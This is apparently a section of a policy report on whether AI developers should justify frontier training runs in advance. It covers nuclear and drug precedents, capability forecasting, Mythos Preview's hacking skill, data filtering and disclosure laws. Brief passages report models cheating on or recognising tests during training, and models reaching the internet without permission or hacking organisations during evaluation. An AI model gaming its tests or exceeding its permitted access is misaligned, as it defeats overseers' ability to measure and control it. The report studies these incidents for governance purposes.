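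The Shoreham plant on Long Island passed the first stage but never opened commercially. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, from LIPA, the island's public power authority, puts the original estimate at $65 million and the final cost at nearly $5.5 billion. In 1983, a year before construction finished, the county legislature voted 15–1 that people could not safely evacuate in an accident, according to Newsday. The plant ran at 5% power in tests, as the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* recounts, before Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated its closure in 1989. The owner agreed to sell it to New York State for $1, Time reported, and customers bore most of the cost.

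Austria had a similar experience with Zwentendorf, a finished reactor that never ran because 50.5% of voters in a November 1978 referendum rejected starting it.

So projects are sometimes refused after enormous spending. But the decisive opposition at Shoreham came from the county and the state. Federal regulators withheld a full-power license for years, then granted one in April 1989, when the deal to close the plant was already in place. At Zwentendorf, voters made the decision. These cases fit Douglas's worry about regulators better than two empty plants might suggest. But we can't infer from two famous failures how many doubtful plants went into service because of momentum.

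Shoreham also shows the limits of an early check. Officials knew the shape of Long Island when they approved the plant, but federal evacuation rules became much stricter after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when construction was already well under way. A first-stage document could have discussed evacuation and still not predicted how much the government would later care about it.

The nuclear industry disliked the risk of late refusal too. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, the NRC created a combined license because of concern that a company might invest heavily and then fail to get an operating license. The combined license, introduced in 1989, lets a company both build and operate a plant, with conditions it must meet before starting up. Settling the main questions early can therefore suit a developer as well as the public, if the developer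 gets a reasonably firm answer. An advance justification doesn't give the developer that assurance if the regulator remains free to refuse later.

#### Medicines

Drug companies routinely abandon a drug after a late trial that cost as much as the imagined training run. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Selling the drug requires a separate approval, based mainly on the trial results.

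Sunk costs don't make refusal impossible. Drug companies and their investors expect most candidates to fail, and a trial that measures an outcome chosen in advance makes failure hard to dispute. But AI developers expect to release their main models, and their tests are less decisive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

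A drug company can generally make a new molecule without the agency's approval, and first needs permission when it wants to give the molecule to a person. Making the molecule is roughly like pre-training an AI model, and the first human trial is roughly like letting the model run code or use the internet. Medicine is therefore a better precedent for a check before risky tests than for one before pre-training. Belfield's comparison with dangerous biological experiments fits a check before pre-training better, because making something in those experiments can itself create the hazard.

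#### Where the comparison fails

A company that stops building a reactor can hardly reuse the concrete, but an AI developer can use its chips for other projects. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) advises developers not to count on a training run staying on schedule, and to have useful projects ready for idle chips. If a trained model is refused release, its developer can also retrain it, restrict what customers may do with it, or use it to generate data for the next model. A developer can sometimes stop a run partway without losing much work. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after seeing signs of cheating, and continued from an earlier copy.

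These differences all weaken the sunk-cost argument when it is applied to AI. But the ease of copying a model strengthens the case for requiring justification before training. A reactor that has never started up can sit idle behind a fence, but someone could copy an unreleased model onto a disk and take it out of the building, even if the company has been refused permission to sell it.

A review of several months adds only modestly to the schedule for a reactor, which takes years to build, but it could last longer than the imagined model's entire 47-day pre-training run.

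### Standards set before the results

Suppose that the company behind the imagined model tests it and finds that it can exploit 34 out of 100 software flaws. If the company never wrote down a limit, it can now decide that the model would only be dangerous at 40. Its staff may even believe this, because by then they have launch plans and have thought of several reasons why the test overstates the model's abilities. If the company had written down a limit of 30, it would have to add safeguards, stop, or explain why it had changed its mind.

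*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would have developers set two kinds of limit during planning: the test result that signals danger, and how strong their protections must be once a model reaches it. The argument for setting limits this early assumes that the company has a stake in the test results and that outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether it revised a limit honestly or for convenience. Both assumptions are plausible for a business that writes and grades its own tests. Whether early commitments restrain people is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from scientific preregistration.

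The company only has to set its standards before it sees the results, so it could wait until just before the test. In practice, though, developers test partly trained models repeatedly, so the company may already have seen some results by then. The start of training is the last point at which everyone can be sure that nobody has seen how the model performs.

A standard fixed before training may turn out to be a bad one. If the model learns to recognize the chosen test, a low score proves little, and the company ought to replace the test. The company may also need to be stricter than it planned. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach extending beyond its frontier safety framework, after early evidence that its Astra model might cross the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). SB 1047's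 final version sensibly called for dated records of revisions, which would have preserved much of the benefit of fixing standards early. But a company that may revise its standards may also weaken them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### Time to prepare

Belfield argues that governments used to learn about powerful new models from corporate blog posts, which left them rushing to respond and could have led to poorly targeted crackdowns. With earlier warning, they could prepare police for criminal misuse. If the company also named its outside testers before training and said how many weeks they would have, anyone could check at release whether the testers got that time.

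The warning is more useful the earlier it comes. Google's sentence about Gemini 4 came twelve weeks before general release. In that time a testing institute could reserve staff, and a bank could perhaps hurry through its security repairs, but a school could not redesign its examinations. Access also takes time to arrange. According to Charnock and Williams' paper, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, and could not query the main model involved. Evaluators would have been better placed if they had agreed terms before the training run.

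But a government can get nearly all of this from a notice. It needs the dates, a rough account of what the company expects the model to do, and a contact at the company, but not an argument that the run is a good idea. The EU already requires such a notice, and could make it more useful by asking about expected abilities as well as compute.

### The case for regulating only use

Opponents of requiring justification before training argue that a company that trains a model and leaves it on a disk has hurt nobody, because harm depends on who uses the model and for what. The same skill at finding software flaws lets a bank repair its systems and a criminal break into them. Laws against hacking and fraud already cover the criminal, and the officials who supervise banks or hospitals know those settings better than a central AI office would. A rule about training burdens harmless uses along with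 harmful ones, and it misses small models used in dangerous settings. Newsom relied partly on this reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047.

The second half of the case is that even tests of a finished model are incomplete, and a prediction made before the model exists should be worse. Anthropic said it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) argues that such tests are unlikely to find every catastrophic risk, because people can apply a model in so many ways and developers keep improving it after release. A confident early document could even do harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, and Bengio and colleagues note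 that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

The point about evidence is largely right about abilities, and is a good reason not to let an early document replace later tests. It is a weak objection to writing down security plans or stopping rules early, because the company decides these and doesn't have to discover them. Developers also have some evidence before training starts, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests using problems found in released models to assess the risks of training the next one.

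The claim that training hurts nobody holds for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, if the weights stay secure. The claim is much less certain for reinforcement learning, in which models run code and use tools. OpenAI's models first reached the internet without permission during training, although the break-in at Hugging Face came later, in an evaluation. A supporter of use-based rules could reply that testing a model is a way of using it, and that the law should cover a developer's own use. That extension would be reasonable and would address much of the concern about harm before release. Theft would then be the main reason to intervene before pre-training.

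In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. The company was asking itself to justify a training run in advance, but the run was part of post-training, so a law that required a document only before pre-training would not have covered it.

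## Can anyone assess a model's risks before it exists?

Before a training run, a developer can estimate fairly precisely how well the finished model will predict text, but is much less able to predict whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. This uncertainty is the main difficulty in writing a risk analysis early, although some parts of the analysis need neither prediction.

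### What a scaling law predicts

During pre-training, a model reads text and repeatedly estimates which token comes next. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this, and falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that really follow. Scaling laws such as Magic's relate the loss to the size of the run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 after training more than 400 models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then built:

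L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data.

Take a model with a trillion weights (N = 10¹²) and 50 trillion training tokens (D = 5 × 10¹³). Its training compute is about 6ND, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as the imagined model with 500 billion weights. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so

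L ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/(10¹²)⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/(5 × 10¹³)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 1.78

A loss of 1.78 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%, as a geometric average. The constants reflect the data and model designs that DeepMind used in 2022, when the largest model in the experiments had about 16 billion weights. A developer today would fit its own constants.

The same constants give the imagined model a loss of 1.81, so five times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.03. Neither number is enough to tell whether the larger model could plan a cyberattack that the smaller one couldn't, or help a novice solve a problem in making a pathogen. One reason is that the loss is an average over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from a discussion of how to attack software, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 1. That would be a large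 improvement in a dangerous subject, but it would lower the average by only 0.0001. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with almost identical losses can differ substantially in what they can do.

### Forecasts of specific abilities

OpenAI gave an early demonstration with GPT-4 in 2023. Shortly after the training run began, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Those predictions were mostly accurate, but they excluded the 15 hardest problems. On one reasoning test, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some abilities remained hard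 to predict.

Later research suggests that the reasoning test was not a rare exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved smoothly as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, accuracy jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, followed a noisy path, or showed no trend. Small changes in method also mattered. Of ten tasks that two studies shared, three followed different trends in each, although the studies differed only in details such as model design and the number of answer choices.

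*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result, that scores on several popular benchmarks (standard tests of ability) can be predicted directly from pre-training compute. The two findings are compatible, because *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) observes that scaling laws often hold "under controlled regimes", and a developer extending its own series of trial runs has far more control than researchers who combine results from other people's models. The developer still has to establish that a particular task scales predictably before relying on the curve.

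Dangerous abilities pose a further problem because small models may not have them. If every trial model scores zero on a hard test, a developer has no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues got around this by giving the models help. They either showed a model part of a worked solution or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. With enough help, even weak models answered some questions correctly. The researchers then fitted a single curve relating accuracy to model size and the amount of help, and used it to predict how a larger model would do with no help.

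The researchers tested this on mathematics problems and difficult exam questions with five families of models. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models in a family predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The average of two forecasts made with hints was off by 3 points. In a series of models built for studying scaling, the researchers used runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points. They had to repeat their small runs to get this accuracy. With mostly one run at each size, the average error in that series was 10.2 points, and it fell to 3.3 after they added repeats and two more sizes.

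This is probably the best evidence that developers can forecast a model's abilities before training it. But the largest model in that series used only a six-hundredth of the imagined model's compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues recommend trying the method on safety tests but did not do so themselves. The method also requires correct worked solutions. A developer can easily get these for school mathematics, but a worked solution to a test about weapons might be too dangerous to write down.

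Forecasts generally improve once training is under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Such a forecast could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it isn't available before the run starts.

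#### Agents

The tests that matter most for cyberattacks involve agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting leading models' scores, but checked them against 38 models' past results on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, not agent tests. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then converted that estimate into a benchmark score. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points, versus 10 to 11 points for the best method based on training compute, perhaps because a release date also reflects improvements in algorithms.

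The researchers then used a closely related method to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 54% for agents with simple tools and 87% for the best available ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. In April 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench challenges the company ran, on every attempt. This suggests that the hacking forecast was too low, though the comparison is imperfect because the result came three months later and left out five challenges. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored that models increasingly use extra computation when they answer.

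Outsiders have trouble checking any forecast based on compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found that developers had not disclosed training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including all those from 2026.

### What happens after pre-training

A forecast based on pre-training alone leaves out much of what the developer and users will later do with the model. Post-training often brings out latent abilities, and *Prescriptive Scaling* cites studies that found large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), forecasting becomes harder with each stage of training, because each stage has its own settings that can go wrong.

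Better tools can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues provided, and 62% with the best software that other developers had built around it. A forecast made before training might therefore describe the weights accurately and still be wrong by nearly a factor of two about what people can do with them.

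Users can also let a model compute for longer. Bengio and colleagues report that this has produced especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Repeated attempts have a similar effect when the user can recognize success. If a model has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack on each independent attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one works. Testers' budgets vary widely. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run at 2 million tokens, while the UK's AI Security Institute allows up to 100 million in its simulated attacks on networks. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of each of those attempts at $3,000 to $5,000.

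A developer could allow for some of this by forecasting a range instead of a single score. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates roughly how well the best models with a given amount of pre-training compute perform after post-training. That upper end is more informative for a risk analysis than the average, but the developer would still have to say which tools and how much computation the forecast assumes.

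### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked to exploit flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so these attacks would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user's browser.

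Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. People at Anthropic may still have expected the capabilities, and the company has given some indication of what it expected.

Anthropic reports that it saw early signs of very strong general abilities during training. It was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour review, the first of its kind, before it let staff use an early version widely from 24 February. The review covered the risk that the model might damage the company's own systems, but not the risk that a criminal could use it. In March, Anthropic wrote that models were worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but that this was unlikely to "last very long". It didn't say when this would change or by how much, and its own staff had already been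 using Mythos Preview since February. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* repeats what Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for simulating attacks, told Bloomberg: "within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different".

According to these statements, Anthropic noticed a general improvement during training and, once it could test the model, discovered how far hacking ability had advanced. None of them is a forecast made before training. Anthropic may have made better forecasts privately. It attributes the model's above-trend progress to specific advances by its human researchers, so it may have known something before the run that outsiders extending a trend did not.

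Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecast that simply extended that trend would not have predicted a model this capable until around November 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models, though in a field that was already improving quickly.

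Testing an early version of Mythos Preview would not have settled the matter. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint (a copy saved during development) was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the version released to partners in April was much stronger. The difference did not show on some benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum. Even after the model was finished, it remained unclear how much better it was at *finding* flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Companies found far more flaws after it arrived, but they had also started spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

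### Which parts depend on the forecast

A risk analysis written before training could contain a forecast of the model's abilities, a plan for tests during training with thresholds for stopping, and a description of security measures. An inaccurate forecast would undermine some of these parts much more than others.

A forecast is least trustworthy when a company uses it to prove that a run is safe. SB 1047's early certificate relied on such a forecast, and companies applying for the EU's exemption may also submit forecast benchmark results. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the company and will accept its arguments only if they "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model is among the most advanced. The high bar makes sense because a forecast that is too low would exempt a model that needed the safeguards. The Commission also has an easier task than judging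 whether a model is dangerous, since it only needs to compare the model with the most advanced ones.

Forecasts are more useful for deciding what to prepare. Suppose a company predicts that its planned model will exploit between 10 and 60 of 100 known software flaws. That range is too wide to show whether the model is safe or dangerous, but it is enough reason to hire testers and build harder tests. Officials could also compare the company's forecasts with the results over several training runs to see whether it tends to underestimate what its models can do.

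**The plan for tests** is a conditional promise, which the company can keep even if its forecast is wrong. Belfield treats it as separate from the company's expectations because "surprises can happen". If the company expects the model to exploit 20 flaws and it exploits 50, a rule to stop at 30 still works.

The plan still requires a forecast, though a smaller one. A partly trained model will score lower than it eventually could with post-training and good tools, so the company has to predict how much the score will rise. Suppose the company would consider a finished model dangerous if it exploited 30 flaws. If the company expects the score to double, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's nearly did with better tools, it should stop training when the model exploits 15. But if the score triples instead, a model that passed the test with 14 will end up exploiting 42. The company can limit this error by testing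 again after each stage of training, since it then has to predict only how much the model will improve before the next test.

A plan can also fail by leaving out a test that would have revealed a danger. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, so a company that tested only for abilities it was deliberately training could have missed it. It is safer to test every model, whatever its purpose, for a fixed list of dangers, and to let staff add tests during the run when the existing ones become too easy. Neither step requires predicting how capable the model will be.

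**The account of security** partly describes the present. Before the run, an inspector can check who has access to the weights, how the company vets its staff, and whether an intruder could copy the files, all without forecasting what the model will be able to do. Whether the protection is sufficient does depend on the model's abilities, but a rough estimate may be enough. A company that expects its next model to be at least as good at hacking as its last one already has a minimum standard of protection to meet.

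Security depends more on the forecast when upgrades are slow. Belfield notes that the highest level on a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND is technically and organizationally difficult to reach, and could require tighter control of access to hardware and software and more staff vetting. If such an upgrade takes six months and pre-training takes 47 days, a company that waits for a worrying test result before upgrading will have to leave its model unfinished for months while the existing weights remain vulnerable. To avoid this, it would have to begin the upgrade well before the run, based on a forecast that may be wrong. Overestimating the risk would waste money and inconvenience staff, but underestimating it could let someone steal the weights, which the company could not get back.

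## Can the purpose and data of a general-purpose model be stated in advance?

A model's purposes and data should be easier to state before training than its risks. The company chooses who the model is for and which files it will learn from, but it cannot yet know, for example, how well the model will attack software. However, companies have good reasons to describe purposes and data so broadly that the description would fit almost any model.

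### Purposes that exclude something

Suppose the company behind the imagined model with 500 billion weights writes that it is building "a general-purpose assistant". It could then train the model on anything, sell it to anyone and let it run the company's own research without departing from the statement. Comparing the statement with the finished model would therefore not show whether the company had kept to its plan.

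A developer can honestly give generality as its aim, but it also makes narrower decisions for commercial reasons, such as which exercises to buy for reinforcement learning, and it can write those down.

| What the company states | Example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Adults who write software for businesses | Launching the model in an app for schoolchildren |
| Abilities it will train deliberately | Writing and repairing code | Buying thousands of exercises in persuasion |
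| Abilities it will try to avoid | Designing experiments with viruses | Leaving viral genome files in the training data |
| Planned internal uses | Reviewing staff code, with a person approving each change | Letting the model edit its own training software unsupervised |

The company could change its intended users by signing one new contract, so the entry on intended users mostly obliges it to explain the change. The entry on internal uses is the most directly relevant to harm before release.

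CNIL, France's data protection authority, has had to decide how precise such statements can be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organization to process personal data only for a purpose that is "specified, explicit and legitimate". Web text contains a lot of personal data, so the rule applies to most large language models. CNIL wants the developer to define the purpose as soon as the project starts, and its checklist for developers, *Development of AI Systems* (2026), repeats this for the design phase. That is earlier than any deadline in the AI Act or SB 53.

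When the developer knows the model's final use, such as counting train passengers in photographs, that use determines the purpose of training. For a general-purpose model, CNIL requires the developer to state the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. CNIL would accept, as a stated purpose, developing a large language model that can answer questions, write emails, reports and code, and translate, summarize and classify text. It would reject "development of a generative AI model" because that description names no capabilities.

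A developer can state the purpose of a general-purpose model early, at least to a regulator's satisfaction. But the example CNIL accepts would fit nearly every chatbot. CNIL only recommends including the details that would narrow the purpose: the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions the developer has ruled out by design, and the conditions of use. It also suggests that developers could specify design limits at the end of testing. This makes sense for limits that must be measured, such as how fast a model processes video, but a limit written after testing doesn't commit the developer in advance.

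The GDPR gives developers a reason to state a broad purpose. An organization may not later use personal data in a way that is incompatible with its original purpose, so a developer that lists specific capabilities may have to justify adding another. A broad purpose also makes it easier to argue that the developer needs a lot of data. A mandatory list of exclusions would counteract this breadth, because each exclusion would narrow what the developer could do.

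### Moonshot's attempt to leave out hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights that it planned to let anyone download. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding material. Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

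A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add filters after training and tighten them later. Moonshot could not depend on filters, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them, so its best chance to limit the skill was during training.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, so their effect can be measured. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's internal test, in which the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its choosing. The targets include the Linux kernel, with defenses switched on. Within three attempts, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin,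 2026).

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably remained because a model that is very good at software will also be fairly good at breaking it. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

Removing hacking data and avoiding hacking ability are therefore different commitments, and a company could keep the first while largely failing at the second. An advance justification would need to state the planned removal, which an auditor can check in the files, and a test score that the company intends to stay below. Moonshot used a looser standard. According to Maier, it said that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, the acceptable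 level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

The timing also complicates the case for a single document before pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts apparently came after the large pre-training run. Maier places them in reinforcement learning and in "mid-training", a stage of further training on selected data shortly after pre-training. Moonshot had seen hacking scores rise as it scaled up post-training, and traced the rise to security material in those two stages. It learned from this earlier training that the cuts were needed, and had to decide on them before training the version it released. A company's stated purposes would include a decision like this only if the company revised them before each large stage of training.

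Some data has to be excluded before pre-training, because a developer that decides later will already have a model trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, although they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. The models were small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

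### What a developer can list

Just before pre-training, a developer can list each data source and its share of the total, the licenses, and the filters it applied, and can state whether the files contain personal data or biological sequences. A table of a few hundred sources would be manageable, though nobody could read a list of every document in 20 trillion tokens.

Much of the data used in the later stages of training does not exist when the run starts. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model that learned from 15.5 trillion tokens in pre-training. In post-training, the team generated large amounts of artificial data to teach the model to act as an agent, and the model then learned from its own interactions with real and simulated environments. The team could not have listed those interactions in advance, because the model had not produced them yet. A developer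 could instead state which model will generate the data, what kinds of task it will set, and how it will grade the answers.

Naming the model that generated training data also matters for legal reasons. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. They suggest that requiring companies to disclose where their data came from might discourage them from taking it from services that prohibit such use.

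### Disclosure at release

The EU and California already require public summaries of training data, but both tie them to a model's release. In the EU, a provider must complete a template from the European Commission (2025) before it puts a model on the market. The six-page form covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers should update the summary every six months, or sooner if further training changes the data significantly.

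California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources and what each is for, the rough number of data points, any use of synthetic data, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. It must also say whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets. Requiring developers to explain what each source is for connects the data to the model's purpose, which would be useful in an advance justification. But California sets no standard format, so readers may struggle to compare companies.

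An early check found little compliance with the EU rule that developers publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of them had published updated models. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, so the result mostly shows how companies respond to a disclosure duty before they can be fined.

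Shen and colleagues expect problems even with enforcement, and group them into three "fallacies". The first is that the required information often doesn't serve the law's goal. A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her book would need to query the training data, which no current law gives her the right to do. Under AB 2013, she would learn only that the data include some copyrighted works.

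Second, officials may be unable to enforce the duty or check the answers. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. California's Attorney General would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Testing the finished model would reveal little about its training data, since a model can learn from a book without reproducing it. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to nutrition labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled had incorrect labels for vitamin A and C content, but federal agencies later gave up random sampling.

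Disclosure may not change what companies do, and assuming that it will is the third fallacy. If every good model is trained on most of the web, a customer who dislikes this has no good alternative. A company can also technically comply with the law by using a phrase like "publicly available online content", or hide the important sources among thousands of others.

An earlier deadline would help with the third problem. Before the run, a company can drop a doubtful dataset by deleting some files, but removing its influence afterward may mean training the model again. CNIL tells developers to plan for retraining in principle, but accepts filters on the model's output where retraining would be disproportionate. An earlier deadline would help only a little with enforcement and wouldn't fix a badly chosen question, and the company would still need a reason to change its plans.

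### The pirated books

The copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how one company chose data without outside review. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, before it had released a product. He ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

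Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, mainly because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of market harm. According to the court record, Meta had discussed paying publishers for licenses, but turned to Library Genesis, a pirate collection, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

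A required record of sources probably would not have changed these decisions if it had been private. Staff at both companies knew where the books came from, and Meta's employees wrote down their doubts. In its checklist, CNIL now tells developers who reuse a dataset to ask whether it is the result of a crime. An honest answer about Library Genesis would have been yes, but Meta's managers had roughly that information and went ahead.

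A record that a regulator or publishers would read before training might well have deterred Anthropic from using pirated books. The company had a lawful alternative. In 2024 it began buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages, which Judge Alsup found to be fair use. This cost many millions of dollars, far less than the settlement. By 2024 Anthropic had become wary of pirated books for legal reasons. It would have had those reasons sooner if it had expected an outsider to see its sources in 2021, although a new company with little money might still have taken the risk.

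A document due just before pre-training would still have come too late for part of the problem. Anthropic faced liability for acquiring and keeping the books, and Alsup noted that it kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them again. A list of the data in a particular run could omit those copies. To include them, the company would have to start the record when it acquires a dataset.

### The incentive to write less

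Meta became less open about its training data during 2023. In February, its paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 mostly pirated books, as a source. Writers cited that paper when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit was probably too recent to have caused the change, and Meta also had competitors to consider. But every other developer could see that Meta's openness about the first model had given the writers evidence.

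Damages for copyright infringement can far exceed the penalty for failing to disclose training data. US copyright law allows a court to award up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 works, those maximums come to $15 billion and $75 billion. Courts seldom award that much, but a memo identifying a source as pirated could move a case from the lower limit to the higher. The penalty under AB 2013 is $2,500. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break the disclosure rule to avoid the risk of larger copyright damages, and Belfield mentions the same concern about sharing data before training.

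A company that is afraid of creating evidence against itself may decide not to train on a dataset, as lawmakers want, or may use the dataset and leave it out of the record. Its choice depends on how likely someone is to notice the omission.

The law could let companies file the record confidentially. That would keep a valuable list of sources from competitors, but it would give less protection against lawsuits. A US court can order a company to hand over relevant documents even if they are confidential, so a legislature would have to protect the filing explicitly. Confidentiality would also prevent authors from reading the record, although they have the strongest interest in it. The regulator would have to act for them, for example by checking licenses or searching the files for particular titles.

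Lawmakers could go further and stop plaintiffs from using the document at all. The United States already bars the reports of its air accident investigators from lawsuits for damages. A 2005 patient safety law protects analyses that hospitals prepare for safety organizations, but leaves ordinary medical records available to the courts.

The same division would suit an advance justification, with the risk analysis protected and the list of sources left open to use in court. Staff have to speculate in the risk analysis about what might go wrong, and they will do it more frankly if a plaintiff's lawyer cannot quote it to a jury. The list of sources is factual, and if the law protected it too, a company could name a pirate library in its filing and then stop authors from using the admission.

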